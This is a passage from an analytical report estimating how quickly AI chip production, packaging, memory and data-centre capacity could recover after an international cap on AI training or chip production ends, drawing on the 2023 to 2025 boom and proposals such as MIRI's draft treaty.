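The ranges combine the lags from 2023 to 2025 with published construction times. They are not confidence intervals, and most of the evidence comes from a single boom. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open the closely related question of how long it would take a country to produce AI chips in secret from various starting conditions.

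### What the proposals would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published two detailed proposals. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

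Chip production would continue only where inspectors could track it. If the treaty's council (at first only the United States and China) chose to limit annual output, the limit would leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". The draft treaty also bans research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. The council would have to agree unanimously to any sale of machines for making AI chips.

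A country could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. A country that complied would have almost nothing to restart with. If all the members ended the treaty together, or one ignored the rule, the chips and factories would still be there.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a stricter plan in which governments stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. They think rival countries could easily check that factories had shut, for example from satellite images and electricity use. They consider control of existing chips helpful but perhaps unnecessary, because the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. That argument has become weaker since they published it in July 2025. By Epoch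 AI's estimates, NVIDIA sold 5.3 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025, almost 40 percent of its total from the spring of 2022 to the end of 2025.

Other proposals focus less on chip production. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China. In Gan's summary, the deal begins in 2029, pauses frontier AI development in 2035 and lets it resume in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the plan also allows for tradable limits on consumer hardware if production of that hardware seems likely to reach about twice the current level.

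A cap might also end gradually. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a training limit that rises in steps. Raising a training limit doesn't require new chips, but production quotas that rose in steps would give chipmakers a schedule to plan around.

### If the cap covered only training

Companies would already be using their chips to run existing models, and could switch some of those chips to training as soon as the cap ended.

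Developers would probably also have many more chips than when the cap began. Total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, or doubled roughly every seven months. Gan's model assumes it doubles every six months, which is slightly fast but reasonable if chip production is unrestricted. After a two-year cap that limited only training, developers would have 11 times their original computing power at the measured rate, or 16 times at Gan's assumed rate. In Gan's example, this growth makes a voluntary agreement unsustainable after about 19 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain. Limiting chip production to replacements would remove most of the growth.

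A first large run would need only a small part of the existing stock. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the same figure to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

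Suppose that a company trains a model on H100s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500 chips

At the end of 2025, NVIDIA was selling about that many H100-equivalents every day. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025. At 40 percent of its full speed, Colossus could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

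The user backslashN argued that the disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller ones might be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's leading models, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, because the disclosure said "most". A run of 10^27 operations would occupy 325,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, and NVIDIA was selling that many every ten days.

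A company also needs chips for work other than the final run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that by late 2027 the leading AI company would use about 20 percent of its computing power for training runs and 35 percent for research experiments. On that split, a company able to spare 32,500 chips for a run would have about 160,000 in total. New chips would therefore have more effect on how many companies could train large models, and how quickly they could experiment, than on whether a first run could begin.

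Better algorithms would further reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If research continued without restriction during a three-year cap, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^24, only four times the draft treaty's limit. The draft restricts AI research partly for this reason.

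The monitoring itself could cause some delay. The draft lets inspectors limit the connections between chips, so that a cluster can run models but not train them efficiently, or keep chips switched off if nobody can verify their use. Owners would then have to rewire or restart their clusters when the cap ended. That should be faster than building a data centre but might still take weeks or months.

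### If chipmakers kept idle lines

A production quota that covered only replacements would leave most capacity idle at first. NVIDIA's sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 22 percent of everything it had sold since the spring of 2022. Four such quarters would equal 87 percent of that total. If chips last five years, their owners need to replace only 20 percent of them each year:

87 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.4

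Factories that kept all their machines could therefore raise output to about 4.4 times the quota. The multiple is 3.5 if we assume a four-year life and 5.2 if we assume a six-year life. Any expansion the quota allowed would reduce these multiples, because the lines would be less idle.

Doubling would then take about as long as making a chip, five to eight months from wafer start to sale. If the treaty let TSMC store finished wafers, as TSMC did in 2023, the remaining steps would take two to three months. Both figures assume that the lines have staff and materials on the first day and enough memory is ready when packaging begins.

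Reaching five times the quota would take the same five to eight months if the idle lines were large enough. If they weren't, TSMC would be in a position similar to the one it faced in 2023, when its original packaging lines could handle roughly two and a half times NVIDIA's late-2022 sales. NVIDIA's sales reached five times their 2022 level between 15.5 and 23.5 months after ChatGPT's release, or 11 to 19 months after TSMC disclosed the request for more packaging. The request is the better starting point here, because chipmakers would not need months to notice that a cap had ended.

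For a complete moratorium, the natural baseline is output before it began, because output at its end would be zero and couldn't be doubled. If every line had stayed in working order, chipmakers could return to that earlier level in five to eight months, plus the time needed to restart the machines. The boom can't be used to estimate restart times, because it didn't involve advanced lines that had stood idle for years.

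Companies also have little reason to keep machines idle. Micron's spare wafer capacity disappeared within nine months in 2023 and 2024 as it moved machines to newer processes. A government that wanted to be able to restart production quickly might have to pay chipmakers to maintain their lines. Without such payments, it is reasonable to assume that idle lines would still be available after a cap of a year or two, but not after a cap of ten years.

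### If machines or buildings were missing

A cap on only AI chips would probably not remove the wafer lines, because TSMC could use them for smartphones and other products, then switch them back. Packaging and HBM lines would be more at risk, because AI chips use most of their output. The most likely result of a long cap is therefore a shortage of packaging and memory machines.

TSMC's packaging capacity doubled 8 to 11 months after the request of April 2023, and a chip takes about two more months to go from packaging to sale, which gives 10 to 13 months from request to sale. At that time, packaging machines took less than six months to arrive. By October 2024, the wait for a newly ordered machine was at least 14 months, and adding the extra 8 months raises the top of the range to 21 months.

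By the same method, a fivefold increase in packaging capacity took 20 to 24 months from the request, or 22 to 26 months including the time to sale. Capacity was 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month before the expansion. If it grew steadily between Epoch AI's year-end estimates, it reached five times that level between the end of December 2024 and the end of April 2025. A longer wait for machines could again add 8 months.

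Sales of high-bandwidth memory support this estimate. In the last quarter of 2024, about 21 months after the first reports of surging orders, they were almost seven times the quarterly average for 2023. Some of that rise came from higher prices, so physical output grew more slowly than sales.

If the wafer lines had also lost their machines, lithography would probably limit how quickly chip supply could recover. ASML's lead time is 12 to 18 months, and making a chip takes another 5 to 8, for a total of 17 to 26 months, not counting installation.

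New plants take longer still:

total wait = construction + part of the ramp + time to make a chip

Construction takes 19 to 36 months, if the range runs from VerWey's shortest regional average to TSMC's upper estimate. The ramp from first production to full output takes another 12 to 24. Suppose that the new plants are large enough to raise total output to five times the capped level, and that their output grows steadily. They would then double total output a quarter of the way through the ramp:

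- **Twice the capped output:** 19 + 3 + 5 = 27 months at the fastest, and 36 + 6 + 8 = 50 at the slowest.
- **Five times the capped output:** 19 + 12 + 5 = 36 months at the fastest, and 36 + 24 + 8 = 68 at the slowest.

These figures leave out the time needed for permits, and they apply only if toolmakers such as ASML are still in business. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need "a decade or more" to build AI infrastructure if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain. That is about twice the slowest figure above, which seems plausible if companies had to recreate the chipmaking machines before equipping a plant. The draft treaty does not call for such dismantling, because Scher and colleagues think monitoring can work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

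### From delivered chips to a working cluster

New chips need a building with power, cooling and a network before they can be used. Citing Epoch AI's data for 2026, Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about 4 months. The fastest planned site of around a gigawatt will take 12 months.

Companies can build data centres while factories make the chips, so these construction times don't simply add to the chip lag. Suppose both start on the day the cap ends and the first new chips arrive after 5 to 8 months. A data centre that takes 4 months to build would be ready in time, but one that takes 12 months would delay the chips' use by 4 to 7 months. Ordinary projects would take longer than these record cases.

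Electricity could take longer than either. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households use. But at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 32,500 H100s would need about 49 megawatts, which a company could probably get by switching off other work at an existing site.

Powering the chips from a full return to production would be much harder. Dean estimated that data centres would need 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025. At that rate, the 2.96 million H100-equivalents that NVIDIA sold in the last quarter of that year would need 2.2 gigawatts, and a full year of sales at that pace would need almost 9 gigawatts. Cloud companies plan their electricity supply years ahead. If they stopped planning during a cap, chips might arrive well before the power to run them.

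Pilz and colleagues also expect power to be the main limit on larger AI supercomputers, but note that companies could spread a training run across several sites. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* calls physical infrastructure the binding constraint on AI as a whole.

### What would shorten the wait

Knowing the end date in advance would help most. Companies that knew when a cap would end could avoid both the 4.6 months that passed in 2023 before the packaging request became known and the six months over which TSMC spread its machine orders. If new packaging machines had a six-month lead time and took two to four months to install, 12 months' notice would be enough to have them ready before the cap expired.

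Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last months to prepare, so the limits might have to cover preparations too. The draft treaty's rule on sales of chipmaking machines would cover some of them. A quota that counted only finished chips would let companies fill their lines with unfinished wafers and memory stacks, then finish them as soon as the cap ended. The draft would track production from the wafer onwards, including HBM, so inspectors should at least notice the stock growing.

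Chipmakers would also expand sooner if they were confident about demand, since doubts about it made TSMC cautious throughout the boom. Before a cap ended, buyers could sign contracts that guaranteed payment. They could probably afford to. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that chip plants cost little compared with what companies already spend on AI hardware, and that NVIDIA could subsidise whole generations of them. But if governments seemed likely to bring the cap back, chipmakers would have a new reason to hesitate.

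### What would lengthen it

Skilled staff would be hard to replace after a long cap. Many of the engineers who ran packaging and HBM lines would have retired or changed jobs after ten years without AI chips. TSMC struggled to staff its first Arizona plant even though it could send experienced technicians from Taiwan.

Packaging lines also depend on specialised toolmakers, and those that relied on AI orders might have gone bankrupt or moved to other products. The lags of 2023 to 2025 don't reflect losses like these, because suppliers were then recovering from a slump of about a year and still had their staff and designs.

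Chipmakers might have no better design ready either. The change from the A100 to the H100 accounted for about half of the growth in NVIDIA's annual sales of computing power in 2023. Because the draft treaty bans research into better chips, a similar gain would be possible only if a company had finished a new design before the cap began. Otherwise, computing power would grow only as fast as the number of chips. The 11.5 months it took for sales of computing power to grow fivefold is therefore too short to use as a forecast.

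Shortages of several components at once would cause more delay than any one of them, because a chip needs every part. For example, suppose that wafers, memory, packaging and electricity each have an 80 percent chance of being ready within a year, and that these chances are independent. All four would be ready with a probability of only 41 percent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

In 2023, wafers were plentiful, so money and attention could go to packaging and memory. By 2026, wafers, packaging and testing machines were all scarce.

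### Two readings of 2023 to 2025

On one reading of the boom, other countries would have little warning if a cap lapsed. Chip sales grew fivefold within two years, and packaging capacity grew roughly eightfold in three, although nobody had planned for the surge and TSMC doubted it would last. Chipmakers repeatedly beat outsiders' forecasts. They also kept expanding after their idle lines were full. The computing power NVIDIA sold rose 2.4-fold in the year to the last quarter of 2025, long after the company had outgrown TSMC's original packaging lines. Companies that knew a surge was coming might expand even faster.

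The other reading is that supply grew quickly because so much was already in place. NVIDIA had finished designing the H100, SK Hynix had an approved memory product, and TSMC had an almost empty packaging plant. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's N5 and N3 lines in 2023, when some of those lines were reportedly running at 70 percent of capacity. Some of the electricity also came from spare capacity. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, American data centres spent two decades taking over power infrastructure left by departing industries. A long cap could use up or remove most of these advantages.

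The first reading fits packaging and memory better, because suppliers expanded both several-fold with new machines. The second fits logic wafers, which came mostly from plants that TSMC had built or started before the boom. In April 2025, Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip supply over the next three years. Nine months later, Wei called them the bottleneck and did not expect the gap to narrow before 2028.

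Which of the two readings applies at the end of a cap depends largely on how long the cap lasted. A short cap would create spare capacity. High-performance computing, including AI chips, brought in about two-thirds of TSMC's revenue in mid-2026, so a halt to AI chips would free a large part of its most advanced lines. During a ten-year cap, TSMC could fill those lines with other products or stop replacing them, and packaging and memory makers could scrap their machines. But some modern wafer plants would survive as long as people still bought advanced phones and computers. Once the cap ended, buyers would therefore be waiting mainly for packaging and memory, for 10 to 34 months.
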